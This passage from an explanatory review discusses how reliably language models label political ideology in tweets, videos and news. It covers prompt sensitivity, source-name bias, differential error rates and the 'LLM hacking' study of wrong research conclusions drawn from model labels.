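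Naming the source in the prompt can lead a model to misclassify text it would otherwise get right. *Whose Side Are You On?* identifies 21 YouTube videos in its test set that came from conservative channels but were labelled liberal or neutral. GPT-4o classified 45 per cent of them correctly from their titles, but none when the prompt also named the channel. For 40 videos that were not liberal but came from liberal channels, adding the name raised accuracy from 63 to 66 per cent. These samples are small, but they show that a higher overall score can come with more errors on texts that depart from their source's usual political position.

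Leaving out the name of the politician or news outlet only helps if the text does not reveal it. A politician's tweet may mention a state, a bill or a campaign, and a news article may quote the outlet's own reporters. This is less of a problem with ordinary users, because a model is unlikely to have information about their politics.

### Different prompts, different labels

A language model's accuracy depends on how the question is worded. Wang and colleagues tried several prompts on the articles collected by Baly and colleagues. With a short definition of each class, GPT-4o was 62 per cent accurate. A second prompt, which had almost the same definitions but began by telling the model that it was a political expert, scored 57 per cent. A longer prompt listing typical left and right positions scored 59 per cent, even though it also named some centrist outlets. Asking the model to criticise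 its first answer and decide again gave 51 per cent. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-3.5 scored only 40 per cent with the first prompt.

The format requested for an answer can change the label a language model gives. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label 60 news items twice, once with a one-sentence explanation and once with three bullet points, and 8 of the labels changed. Asking for reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy. On YouTube titles, telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 64 to 62 per cent.

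A researcher with labelled tweets can choose the prompt that works best on them. Without labelled tweets, there is no good way to choose, and the prompt that works best on news may not work best on tweets. Companies also replace commercial models and do not keep the old versions available for replication. For this reason, Burnham and colleagues recommend open models, as do Le Mens and Gallego, provided the open models are as accurate as the commercial ones.

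### When labelling errors change a study's conclusion

Most researchers label posts to answer another question, such as whether one platform has more right-wing content than another. Accuracy alone does not tell them whether the answer will be right. In an invented example, 40 per cent of the posts on forum A lean right and 45 per cent of those on forum B. On both forums, a model mislabels 10 per cent of left-leaning posts as right-leaning. It recognises 90 per cent of the right-leaning posts on forum A but only 70 per cent on forum B, where people are more sarcastic. The measured share of right-leaning posts is then

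- forum A: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 42%
- forum B: 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 37%

The model is 90 per cent accurate on forum A and 81 per cent accurate on forum B, yet the study concludes that A has more right-leaning posts. If the error rates had been the same on both forums, the measured difference would have shrunk from 5 points to 4 but kept its direction. Domain shift is a problem for such comparisons because it makes the error rates differ.

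Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often researchers would reach wrong conclusions by using a language model's labels. They call it "LLM hacking" when such errors result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended them. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science, including labelling the ideology of tweets and news articles. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the human or otherwise known labels and once with the model's, and counted an error when the two conclusions differed.

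With GPT-4o's labels, 26 per cent of the differences that did not exist according to the reference labels appeared statistically significant. Of the differences that did exist, GPT-4o's labels missed 32 per cent and reversed 4 per cent. Baumann and colleagues add the three rates and divide by two, which weights real and absent differences equally:

(26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 ≈ 31%

The smallest models had an overall risk of about 50 per cent. Risk also varied by task, from 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent for some models on tasks that included the ideology of tweets.

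The 31 per cent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. A test that just reaches significance with human labels and just misses it with the model's labels counts as a wrong conclusion, even if the two estimates are almost equal. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred further from it, and reversed results are clearly errors.

Better prompts do little to prevent wrong conclusions. In a regression predicting the errors, prompt style accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation, while the task accounted for 21 per cent. The regression explained only 15 per cent of all variation, so the errors were mostly unpredictable. Someone who wanted a particular result could often get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced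 a statistically significant one. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 70 per cent.

Human labels are the most direct remedy. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no model labels, false positives fell to around 10 per cent. Combining those human labels with uncorrected model labels left the rate at 30 to 40 per cent. Statistical methods that use the human labels to estimate and correct the model's errors also reduced false positives, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Small samples of human labels also miss real differences. With 1,000 human labels and none from a model, the overall risk of error was still about 20 per cent.
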